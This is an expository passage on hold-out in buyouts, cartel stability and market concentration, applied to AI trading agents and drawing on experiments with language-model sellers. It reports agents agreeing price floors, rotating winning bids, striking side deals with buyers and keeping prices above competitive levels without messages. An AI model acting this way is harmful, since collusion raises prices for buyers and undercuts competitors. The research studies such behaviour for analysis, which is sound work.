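If exactly one rival sells, A then buys the other for 16. When delay does not reduce payoffs, A's expected payoff is 9 + 4p − 9p², which is highest at p = 2/9. A then offers each rival about 10.56 and expects a payoff of 9.44, slightly more than the 9 it earns by competing. There is a 60% chance that neither rival sells, 35% that one does and 5% that both do.

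This small gain depends on the rivals believing that A will not bid again if both refuse. At a real interest rate of 5%, Prokop calculates that a single round of bidding gains the buyer 4.2% of the value of its business. If the buyer can repeat its offer every period, the gain shrinks to a third of 1%. A rival that refuses in one period can still sell in the next, so each rival's chance of selling falls from 21% to 1.7% per period.

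Prokop concludes that the market itself will stop one firm from buying up two rivals, since the costs of arranging an acquisition would easily exceed such a gain. This argument is weaker for software agents, which might need only a few messages to make and accept an offer. A monopoly can also still arise when a sale is unlikely in each round. With yearly bids and a 1.7% chance for each rival, at least one sells in 3.4% of years, so A would wait about 30 years on average for the first sale. Bidding more often would not shorten the wait much, because each rival would be even less likely to accept any one bid.

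Evidence from real takeovers fits the prediction that sellers gain more than buyers. Fridolfsson and Stennek (1999) report that the target's share price usually rises when a merger is announced, while the buyer's shareholders roughly break even. Mackay quotes an account of the formation of U.S. Steel in 1901, in which the organisers paid so much for the companies they combined that many people suspected fraud. This is weak evidence for hold-out in particular, because firms also buy one another to cut costs or acquire products, and several buyers bidding for one target would push up its price too.

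### Offers that take effect only if everyone accepts

A can remove the reward for holding out by making its offers to B and C valid only if both accept. If B refuses, A buys neither business, three sellers remain and B earns 9. B therefore gains by accepting anything above 9, and so does C. A can pay each slightly more than 9 and keep almost 18.

Segal shows that this works generally when the buyer can make each deal depend on everyone's answer. The buyer proposes the outcome with the largest total gain and threatens anyone who refuses with the worst alternative its contracts allow. In the three-seller market, its worst threat against B is to cancel the purchase of C.

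The threat has to be binding. If B refuses and C accepts, A will be tempted to buy C for a little over 9 anyway, then buy B for 16 and keep almost 11, which is better for A than going back to 9. If B expects this, it will refuse. A could put its money in a program that releases it only when both rivals have signed, but it would also need a way to rule out later bids made with other money, such as a platform that allows each buyer only one bid.

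Even then, A may not keep the full 18. Mackay notes that a contract requiring everyone's consent lets each owner demand a special premium, and the last to sign can demand concessions from all the others. The three sellers gain 9 in total from the deal, and any of them can block it. If they bargained as equals, they might well split the gain equally and end with 12 each. A gets nearly all of the gain only if B and C can accept or reject its offer but not counter it, much like the first proposer in a vote that allows no amendments.

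Conditional offers become fragile when there are many rivals. Segal considers what happens if each agent has a small chance of being unable to reply, for instance because its acceptance is lost in the mail. For a software agent, the cause might be a timeout or a badly formatted message. If every rival wants to sell but each reply fails 1% of the time, an offer that needs two acceptances goes through 98% of the time, while one that needs 100 goes through only 37% of the time. If the buyer instead required just 90 acceptances out of 100, one refusal would rarely change the result, so each rival could refuse and expect to profit from the others' sales.

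A might also keep its offers secret. If B and C expect no buyouts, A can privately offer each of them a little over 9. Each believes the other is staying, so both sell and A keeps almost 18. If they learn to expect this, each will ask for 16 and A will stop buying, which gives them reason to expect no buyouts again. Whatever fixed pattern of sales its rivals expect, A will want to depart from it. This reasoning follows Segal's assumption that an agent who receives an unexpected offer still believes the others have received the usual ones. A more suspicious agent would ask why A had changed its offer, and B and C could tell each other what A had offered.

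### Two partners buy out the third

A and B can also pool their money and buy C. Their gain depends on the price and on what they do afterwards. If they close C's business and go on competing with each other, each earns 16 and pays half the price. If they also combine their own businesses, they have 36 to share after paying C.

| Price paid to C | Each partner if A and B still compete | Each partner if A and B combine |
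|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 14 | 9 | 11 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 |

Partners that combine end up with more than 9 each at any price in this range, but those that keep competing gain only if they pay less than 14.

The price C can demand depends on whether A and B combine before they buy it. If they do, C can refuse their offer and earn 16 as their only competitor, so they have to pay 16 and keep 10 each. If they agree to combine only once C has sold, C earns 9 by refusing, because all three remain separate sellers. A and B may then be able to buy C for little more than 9 and keep nearly 13.5 each. They should therefore make their own merger conditional on the purchase, for the same reason that A makes its two offers conditional on each other.

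Partners that plan to keep competing with each other also have to agree on who pays. Suppose C costs at least 9, and its departure would raise the profits of A and B by 7 each. Neither would buy C alone, but their combined gain of 14 would cover a price of 9. Each would still prefer the other to pay. If one partner's contribution arrives late or not at all, the other has to abandon the purchase or pay the full 9 for a gain of 7, so they need to deposit their shares with a third party before making an offer.

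Prokop reports that Kamien and Zang (1993) found that two buyers can monopolise a four-firm industry that is too large for one. Rough arithmetic suggests why. Suppose each of the four firms earns 5.76. If one tried to buy the other three at once, each could hold out for the 16 it would earn as the buyer's only competitor, so the buyer would have to pay 48 for a monopoly worth 36. But if two firms each bid for one of the others, a target that refused would still face two competitors and earn only 9. The buyers can therefore pay 9 each and then merge as equals. Each receives 18, half the monopoly's value, and has 9 left after its purchase, more than the original 5.76.

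When the buyout price is above 12, C earns more than A and B, the partners who buy it out. At a price of 16, C gets 16 while A and B keep 10 each. Each agent would then rather be bought out than be a buyer, so each may wait for the other two to form a partnership and make it an offer. If all three wait, they keep competing and earn 9 each.

How serious this problem is depends on what they can renegotiate. Gomes, in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, models agents that write and rewrite contracts over time when their agreements also affect outsiders. If a deal among all the agents yields the most in total, they reach it without delay. Delays arise when agreements benefit outsiders and a deal among all the agents is not the best for the group. By that reasoning, the three sellers should settle quickly, since a deal among all three earns 36, the most they can get. But if running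 all three businesses together cost an extra 5, they would have only 31 to share, less than the 32 that two competing businesses earn. Each seller would then have more reason to wait for the others to make a deal without it.

Agents may also have to pool their money because none of them can afford to buy out a rival alone. In the Buyout Game, a benchmark from June 2026, eight language models start with unequal balances. They make private transfers to one another, vote publicly and eventually reach a buyout phase.

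### When sellers name prices

The hold-out problem in these examples depends on two competing sellers still earning a good profit. If sellers with identical goods and ample capacity compete on price, even two of them drive the price down to cost, so C would earn nothing as the only competitor left outside. A merger that leaves C outside would neither gain nor lose money for the merging sellers, because everyone earns zero before and after it.

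A buyer of both rivals is in a much stronger position here than when sellers choose quantities. B and C have no profits to lose, so A can offer each a tiny sum and keep almost all of the 36, provided A can make final offers. If C sells first and B can bargain, B's consent is worth 36 to A, and B might get half of that.

Many agents sell goods that are not quite identical, such as drinks from machines on different streets. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985 that mergers of any size can be profitable for such sellers if they compete by setting prices. When the merged sellers raise their prices, outsiders raise theirs too, so the merged business loses fewer customers. If sellers choose quantities instead, outsiders respond to a merger by producing more, which pushes the price back down. The loss that Salant and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to agents that compete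 mainly on price.

### Scarce assets and cheap competitors

In the three-seller market, a seller can expand its output at no cost, so buying a rival's machine adds nothing to what the buyer can produce and does not stop an outsider from producing more. The result changes if capacity is scarce. Suppose each seller has one machine that can supply at most 3 units. If A and B merge and cut their combined output to 4.5, C cannot respond by producing more. The price stays at 4.5, and the merged business earns 20.25, more than the 18 in total that A and B earned separately.

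Martin Perry and Robert Porter made a similar point in 1985 with a model in which the industry's total productive capital is fixed, so a firm that buys another acquires something outsiders cannot replace. Salant and colleagues had also noted that production costs that rise with output would weaken the outsiders' response and make mergers more profitable. For AI agents, scarce assets might include reserved hours on a computing cluster or a permit for a busy street corner. Control of supplies can also matter, as when one vending-machine agent became a wholesaler to its rivals.

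With a limit of 3 units per machine, A can also gain by buying just one rival. C would earn 9 if it refused, so A can buy it for about 9, earn 20.25 in competition with B and keep 11.25. A then has a reason to buy B too. B earns 13.5 as the outsider, so if A pays B that amount and becomes the only seller, A keeps 36 − 9 − 13.5 = 13.5, which is more than 11.25. C can foresee this and may refuse to sell for 9 when B will get 13.5 by selling later.

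Mackay describes this as a commitment problem. Owners refuse an early offer because they expect the buyer to return with a higher one. A possible remedy is a most-favoured-nation clause, in which the buyer promises to pay earlier sellers the difference if it later pays someone else more. If A gives C this promise, buying B for 13.5 means paying C another 4.5. A would be left with 9, so it has no reason to return for B, and C can be sure that nobody will sell for more later. But C might still refuse in the hope that A will buy B and leave C outside with 13.5.

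A cartel may suffer less from this commitment problem than a buyer. An agent that joins a cartel keeps its business, so it can leave if later members receive better terms. The organiser therefore gains less by offering low terms first and better ones later. Mackay compares this to renting a durable good rather than selling it, and adds that the costs of monitoring and enforcing the cartel may outweigh the advantage.

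Mackay's argument applies to any resource in fixed supply if buying some of it raises the value of the rest. A developer who buys run-down buildings to restore a neighbourhood also raises the value of the houses whose owners refuse to sell. Similarly, an agent that buys reserved cluster hours to resell at a higher price makes the hours that others hold more valuable, so their owners will ask for more.

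If competitors are cheap to create, buyouts can attract new ones. Suppose A is the only seller and earns 36, and a newcomer, D, can set up a business for 17. If they competed, each would earn 16 before setup costs, so D would lose 1. But once D has entered, A can raise its own earnings from 16 to 36 by buying D out, so any price between 16 and 20 benefits both. If they agree on 18, D makes a profit of 1 without having to run the business. Eric Rasmusen analysed this strategy in 1988 and called it entry for buyout. A could try to deter D by announcing that it never buys newcomers, but D would have no reason to believe this, because A benefits from a purchase once D has entered.

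Buying out D becomes less attractive if many others could also enter the market. After paying 18 to D and 18 to the next newcomer, A would have nothing left of its 36. It would do better to leave D in the market, keep 16 and give the others less reason to enter. D would then lose 1 by entering, so the possibility of many entrants may discourage even the first.

When entry is very cheap, newcomers will enter even without the prospect of a buyout. If a business costs 2 to set up, seven sellers can earn 2.25 each, but an eighth would bring everyone down to about 1.8, less than the setup cost. Buying out one of the seven therefore makes room for another. The owner of an AI trading agent can often start another copy at little cost, so paying for the agent, or for its promise to stop trading, removes a competitor only if something else is scarce, such as the machine's location or the number of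 accounts a platform allows. Otherwise, the former owner could return under a new name and offer to sell again.

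## How coalitions come to control a market

A cartel can raise the price as much as a buyout can, but it is harder to detect from outside. A buyout visibly reduces the number of sellers, while a cartel can leave every seller in business.

### What concentration measures

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. The index is about 3,333 for three equal sellers (3 × 33.33²), 5,000 for two equal sellers and 10,000 for a single seller. Squaring gives more weight to large sellers, so two sellers with shares of 90% and 10% score 8,200. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, write the shares as fractions, so that a monopoly scores 1, and describe anything above 0.25 (2,500 on the percentage scale) as highly concentrated.

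| Sellers | Price | Profit of all sellers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, competing | 3 | 27 | 3,333 |
| Two, competing | 4 | 32 | 5,000 |
| Three, in a cartel | 6 | 36 | 3,333 |
| One | 6 | 36 | 10,000 |

The cartel charges the monopoly price but has the same index as three competing sellers, because the index depends only on shares of sales. All three members have cut their output from 3 units to 2, so each still makes a third of the sales.

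The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration depends on how the market is defined. If three sellers with equal sales take one street each, the index is 10,000 for each street but 3,333 for the three streets together. If they instead take turns winning identical contracts, it is 10,000 for each contract and 3,333 over any three in a row. The index is therefore more useful for judging a proposed merger than for finding a cartel.

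### Four routes to control

A coalition can control a market by setting price floors, limiting output, dividing up customers or products, or rotating winning bids. Members can't respond to a breach they don't notice, and what they have to observe depends on the method.

Under a price floor, no member sells below an agreed price. With a floor of 6 in the three-seller market, buyers take 6 units in total, and each seller earns 12 if the buyers spread their purchases evenly. Members need to see the prices their rivals actually charge. A public price list is enough if everyone sells at the listed price, but a seller may offer private discounts. A member whose sales drop from 2 units to 1 cannot easily tell whether a rival has given a discount or some customers have simply gone elsewhere.

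Under an output limit, the members agree on quantities and leave the price to the market. They need to see or infer one another's output. If the price falls from 6 to 5, each member knows that total output has risen from 6 to 7. In a cartel of two, a member that kept to the agreement knows that the other broke it, but in a cartel of three it can't tell which of the others did. If demand also varies, the price may have fallen without any breach. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that this kind of uncertainty can prevent cooperation. Their agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and all could gain by bidding less. Given a prompt that encouraged cooperation, groups that saw every agent's bid came close to the best joint result, but groups that saw only the total did not.

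Members can also divide up the customers, areas or products. If three sellers each take a third of the customers, each can sell q units at a price of 12 − 3q, so it sells 2 units at 6 and earns 12. A division is relatively easy to police because each seller only has to watch its own customers, and it will lose sales if a rival starts serving them. Members do not need to know one another's prices or even agree on a price. However, they may argue over who gets the best customers.

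Rotation suits contracts that go to a single bidder. The members decide whose turn it is to win, and the others deliberately bid too high or too low to be chosen. They need to know who won each contract and keep a record of the turns. A member that has just let two others win depends on them to let it win next, so rotation requires more patience than an arrangement where everyone profits in every round.

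### When agents can send messages

Agents with a private channel can set up a cartel quickly. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers choose prices rather than quantities. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. One agent had already warned against a price war in round 1 and suggested dividing the market, saying it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches".

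When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching alone does not prove it, because fierce competition between sellers of identical goods also leads to identical prices, at or just above cost. Anthropic does not report how far above the wholesale cost these prices settled or how many games it ran.

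*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes the auction in which DeepSeek R1 urged its rivals to ask for at least 66. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and lasted eight rounds. They submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. The prompt told the agents to maximise their cumulative profit and described an optional chat channel without suggesting what to use it for. Besides proposing price floors, some sellers took turns winning. A GPT-4o seller wrote "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win" and promised its rival the next round.

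In some games, sellers could not message one another, and several made deals with buyers instead. One seller, Claude Opus 4, agreed with a buyer to ask for 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. The low ask and high bid put them ahead of the other sellers and buyers. Such a deal works against those competitors, and it can undercut a price floor that the other sellers are trying to keep.

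The model o3 read the logs and scored the conduct in each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4 among the 13 models compared, which included o3 itself at 51%. These scores are evidence that agents often try to form cartels, but they do not measure how much the attempts raised prices.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers who could message each other with sellers who could not. In each session, five sellers with a cost of $80 per lot faced five buyers who valued each lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, and there were ten sessions under each condition. Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over time.

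| | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 |

The sellers who could talk charged more but earned less. Dividing each group's profit by its average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 80 for the sellers who could not talk. The buyers were also agents and could refuse to pay. With only ten sessions per condition, the confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap, so it is not certain that the messages reduced profits, but there is no sign that they raised them.

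Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, all ten could trade at any price between $80 and $100, and competition alone would not make the price $90. An average of $90.52 is therefore weak evidence that a cartel succeeded. The messages and the similar asks are much better evidence that the sellers attempted one.

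### When agents can only watch the market

Researchers had studied collusion without messages before language models could run a business. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could teach themselves to keep prices high, but only after long and costly training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents that needed no such training. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 periods, and each saw both prices and its own sales and profit.

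In this market, sellers who competed for a single period would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods. With one prompt, the average was 1.69, about halfway between competition and monopoly. With the other, the average was higher, and some agents charged more than the monopoly price.

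Lin and colleagues tested whether two firms would divide a market between them. In each of 50 rounds, both firms chose how much of two products to make. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only the product it can produce more cheaply, each earns 1,800.

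In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, so the concentration index reached 10,000 for each product, compared with about 5,370 under competition. The buyers' benefit fell to 73% of its competitive level, not far above the 67% expected under two full monopolies. Neither firm returned to a product it had abandoned, although it could have earned another 200 in that round by doing so. Specialising also reduced the firms' costs in this run, but GPT-4.1 agents divided the market even when the two costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

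Agents can come to limit output in a similar way. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had five GPT-4 agents run firms with initial market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Each firm chose its output and how much to invest in lowering its costs. Each saw its own results, the price and the total output, but not each rival's output. In three runs of 300 periods, the four largest firms ended up producing less than in the Nash equilibrium, while the smallest produced more. Prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium level.

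The smallest firm's profit rose by the largest proportion, to more than twice the equilibrium level. The firm was in a similar position to a seller who stays outside a merger and benefits when the others cut their output. The market's design magnified this gain. Before investment, a firm's equilibrium margin, or profit per unit, is proportional to its market share, so the smallest firm starts with a seventh of the largest firm's margin. The same price rise therefore increases its margin by seven times as large a percentage as the largest firm's.

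This pattern would also mislead anyone relying on the concentration index, which is 2,500 for the initial shares. Suppose the four largest firms cut their output by 20% and the smallest raises its output by half. The index then falls to about 2,350, so the market looks more competitive even though total output has fallen by 16.5% and the price has risen.

### Shared habits on a resource of fixed capacity

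Agents can also monopolise a resource, or make it useless to everyone, without agreeing on anything. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a simpler version with three or four agents. In each round, every agent either requests one unit of a resource or holds back. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and there is enough for everyone who asked, or if it holds back and the others request more than is available. Otherwise it scores −1. The agents knew the capacity and the number of agents, and saw how many had made requests in recent rounds, but they could not communicate.

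With four agents and a capacity of two, large models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a coin to decide whether to request it would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason similarly from the same history and so make requests at the same time. They also acknowledge that the runs differed in more than model size, so size may not explain the whole gap between large and small models.

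The coin toss is a useful standard for safety, but the scoring rule gives agents a reason to make requests more often. Suppose all four request with probability p. A request succeeds if at most one of the other three makes one, and holding back pays if all three do. An agent is indifferent between the two when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p of about 0.65. Agents that play this way overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to what self-interested play would produce, and only the large models' rate needs a further explanation.

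Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents in their 43 runs into three types by behaviour. Almost half requested the resource in about 85% of rounds and usually met an overload. About a quarter requested it in only 20% of rounds, and their longest spell without it averaged 73.5 rounds. The rest requested it in 59% of rounds and had the highest success rate per request. Mori and Johnson call these types tribes, but they were not coalitions, because most agents of the same type never played in the same game and did not act together.

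The figures for the large models are also hard to reconcile. With a capacity of two, an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from four-player games in the most successful type, whose 42 members contributed to an overload in 21% of rounds on average. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same runs.

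Groups that act alike can raise or lower overload, depending on capacity. Suppose seven agents each make a request half the time. They may decide separately, or they may form two groups of three whose members always make the same choice, leaving one agent alone. The table gives the share of rounds with an overload.

| Capacity | Seven agents deciding separately | Groups of 3, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
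| 1 | 94% | 75% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 25% |
| 6 | 1% | 13% |

Average demand is 3.5 in both columns, but groups make demand vary more from round to round. When capacity is 1 or 2, average demand exceeds it, so wider swings produce more rounds in which the requests fit. When capacity is 5 or 6, average demand fits easily, and only a large swing causes an overload.

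Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found the same reversal in an experiment with seven small language models, where grouping went from reducing overload to increasing it once capacity passed about half the population. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 6 and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 10. Johnson explains the benefit under scarcity by comparing the groups with a single herd. The squares of the group sizes sum to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, against 7² = 49 for a herd of seven, so groups keep demand steadier. This does not explain the harm when capacity is ample, because there Johnson compares the groups with agents whose choices are less correlated.

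Each model in this experiment predicted the next number in a series of past demands. Outside code turned the prediction into a choice and assigned the agents to groups, so the experiment is evidence about how groups affect a shared resource, but not about whether agents form them. Johnson leaves open whether agents would develop such groups through repeated contact.

Johnson also reports that some agents benefit while the system fails. At a capacity of 1, the agents that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5%. During an overload, agents that hold back win and agents that request the resource lose. At least nine-tenths of these wins must therefore have come from holding back, so they don't show that a few agents had captured the resource.

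### Prompts, identical models and small games

One objection to all these experiments is that the researchers' prompts produce the collusion. Prompts can change the result. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium. The agents cooperated when the researchers explained why lower bids would benefit everyone and told each agent to signal with a low bid, match an opponent that did the same and punish one that exploited it. Following such instructions shows that agents can carry out a collusive strategy, but not that they would think of it themselves.

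Smaller changes matter too. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not maintain healthy margins. The message raised the average trade price from $90.52 to $96.26, again without raising total profit. In Mori and Johnson's game with three agents and a capacity of one, the overload rate was 25% when the prompt described every agent as cautious and 89% when it described them all as optimistic.

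Fish and colleagues' two prompts differed by only a few lines, and neither mentioned collusion. One repeated the instruction to protect profitability and led to higher prices, while the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were also above it when the two sellers had different prompts, although the seller with the high-price prompt then earned less than its rival. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make an agent less willing to give up a quick gain for future cooperation. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

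The wording of a prompt therefore affects how high prices go, but these agents charged above competitive prices even without a hint to do so. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) found in *EconEvals* that 36 versions of a prompt made little difference to models' choices between earlier and later rewards. But those choices involve no rival, so the result is weak evidence that wording matters little to pricing.

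A second objection is that copies of one model can predict one another unusually easily. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with cheap models from four providers, in markets of four sellers that could not communicate. It ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, markets with four copies of Claude scored 79%, those with Gemini 72% and those with DeepSeek 24%. GPT agents gained nothing, because they raised their prices so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers.

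Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude tended to be less so. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, as it did in Andon Labs' vending-machine games, but sellers do not need to run the same model to collude.

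Differences in what agents want or know may be a greater obstacle. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 raised prices above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
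| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The difference in model size had almost no effect, which fits Lee's finding that a mixture of models can still collude. Keppo and colleagues found that the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Real firms may well differ in patience and data, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate how easily firms would collude without messages.

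The table is also relevant to a third objection, that the games are too small to represent real markets. Collusion had almost disappeared with five sellers. The figure is higher for three sellers than for two, which is less surprising given that the researchers measure the rise from the competitive price, and adding a seller lowers that price. In Lee's market, a monopoly price would be about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

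Five is not a general limit, since Deshpande and Jacobson's five firms kept prices up without messages, and Anthropic's games had up to eight agents. Lee also cites some evidence from outside the laboratory, though not about language models. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

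Even if the high prices are robust, they may reflect poor optimisation rather than strategy. An agent that never tries a lower price will not discover that doing so would be more profitable. Lee's GPT agents are a clear example, since their high prices did not benefit their owners. Deshpande and Jacobson argue against this explanation for GPT-4 because the model found the equilibrium output in every run against an opponent that always played that output, and also found it against one that always chose its best response to the previous period. This is useful evidence, but learning against a predictable opponent is easier than learning against another agent that is also experimenting.

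They also report that the five firms almost always invested at the equilibrium level. This is less impressive because the most profitable choice was the maximum allowed in 99.8% of decisions. Their other check showed that the market would return to equilibrium within six steps if every firm switched to its best response. This is a property of the market and does little to explain why the agents stayed away from equilibrium.

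Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested the agents' reasoning more directly. They reset games to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several periods. Both results suggest that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected a cut to provoke a response.

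Lee's Gemini agents fit this account less well. They opened with the highest prices and kept them high, while the Claude and DeepSeek agents charged a few cents less and earned more. Once a market had settled, the Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five, so a rival that undercut them would usually have kept the gain.

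## Open exit and what the leaver expects

An unhappy cartel member can announce that it is leaving instead of breaking the agreement in secret, and choose its own output from then on. The other members can respond to the exit, so what the leaver earns depends on whether they keep the cartel going without it.

### Why outsiders do well

If A and B run a cartel in the three-seller market while C stays outside, C earns 16 and A and B earn 8 each. C would earn the same if A and B merged. All three receive the same price, but C sells twice as much as either member because it doesn't limit its output to support the cartel.

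d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) proved in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* that outsiders also earn more than members when the cartel sets the price and outsiders follow it, as in Mackay's model. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that other firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Higher profits outside do not always tempt members to leave. A departure makes the cartel smaller and lowers the price, so the leaver earns less than outsiders did before. Let in(k) be the profit of each member of a cartel with k members, and out(k) the profit of each outsider. d'Aspremont and colleagues define two tests:

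- A cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving: out(k − 1) ≤ in(k).
- It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining: in(k + 1) ≤ out(k).

A stable cartel passes both. In their example, n sellers face a total demand of n × (1 − price), and producing q units costs a seller q²/2. The table shows profits from their formulas for ten sellers, multiplied by 1,000. Without a cartel, each seller would earn 125.

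| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 9 | 156.7 | 196.5 |
| 10 | 166.7 | – |

A member of the full cartel could raise its profit from 166.7 to 196.5 by leaving. In a cartel of three, a member's profit would fall from 127.9 to 127.5 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 130.8 to 130.2 if it joined. Three is the only stable size in this example whenever there are at least four sellers. A cartel of three has little effect in a large market, raising the price by only 2.3% when there are ten sellers.

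d'Aspremont and colleagues also proved that a market of this type always has a stable cartel if the number of sellers is finite. Start with one seller that sets the price, and let outsiders join one at a time for as long as joining pays. The process ends either at a stable size or with every seller in the cartel.

Their theorem does not cover sellers that choose quantities. In the three-seller market, a member of the full cartel earns 12 and could earn 16 by leaving, while a member of a pair earns 8 and could earn 9, so neither cartel is internally stable. With the same demand and no production costs, the only internally stable cartel is one between two sellers who make up the whole market. Each earns 18 and would earn 16 after leaving.

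### Leaving the full cartel

The test of internal stability assumes that the remaining members stay together. In the full cartel, each seller produces 2 units. If C leaves while A and B still produce 4 units between them, C does best by producing 4, which lowers the price to 4 and earns C 16. A and B's 4 units are also their best joint response to C, so they can't raise their joint profit by changing their combined output. But each now earns only 8 and could earn more by abandoning the other.

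| After C leaves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B stay together | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A and B split | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A side payment can't keep A and B together, because their total profit of 16 isn't enough to give each of them 9. If they care only about profit, they will split, and C will end up with 9 instead of the 12 it had in the cartel. C therefore stays in the cartel if it foresees the split, but leaves if it considers only its own move.

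C may be unsure what the others will do. If it thinks they will stay together with probability p, it gains by leaving when

16p + 9(1 − p) > 12,

so when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The same threshold applies to time. In a game of 30 rounds, a seller that leaves at the start comes out ahead if the pair lasts 13 rounds before splitting, but not if it lasts 12.

Foresight can also encourage an agent to leave. In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) describe three agents that produce a public good, which all three can use even if they don't contribute. If they all work together, each gets 1. If one leaves, it gets 2 and the others get 0.25 each, but if those two also split, everyone gets 0. The remaining two will therefore stay together, and an agent that foresees this has good reason to leave.

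Because the value of a coalition depends on how outsiders group themselves, theorists use a partition function, which gives each coalition a separate value for every possible grouping of the others. In the three-seller market, C alone is worth 16 against a pair and 9 against two separate sellers. A characteristic function can include only one of these values. The core is large if a single seller is worth 9, but empty if a single seller is worth 16, because the three shares would then have to add up to at least 48.

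An older convention assumes that the agents who remain will hurt the leaver as much as they can. A and B could flood the market and drive the price to zero, so C would earn nothing alone and should accept any share, however small. Ray and Vohra call this absurd, since A and B have no reason to destroy their own profits.

### What happens to the members left behind

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, developed several concepts of stability, two of which differ only in what happens to the members left behind. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, explains them through a game in which each agent names the coalition it wants to join. Under the gamma rule, a coalition forms only if all its members name it, so a single departure breaks it up into separate agents. Under the delta rule, agents that name the same coalition stay together even if someone else leaves.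 If A and B name the full cartel and C names only itself, gamma produces three separate sellers, while delta keeps A and B together. An arrangement is stable if no agent or group can make all its members better off by changing what it names.

Abe applied both rules to markets like the three-seller one, with members sharing profits equally. Under gamma, the full cartel is stable for any number of sellers, but under delta, no arrangement is stable with three or more. With three, one seller leaves the full cartel to earn 16, the other two split so that each can earn 9, and all three then gain by forming the cartel again. Three separate sellers would pass the stability tests of d'Aspremont and colleagues, which cover only one seller's move at a time.

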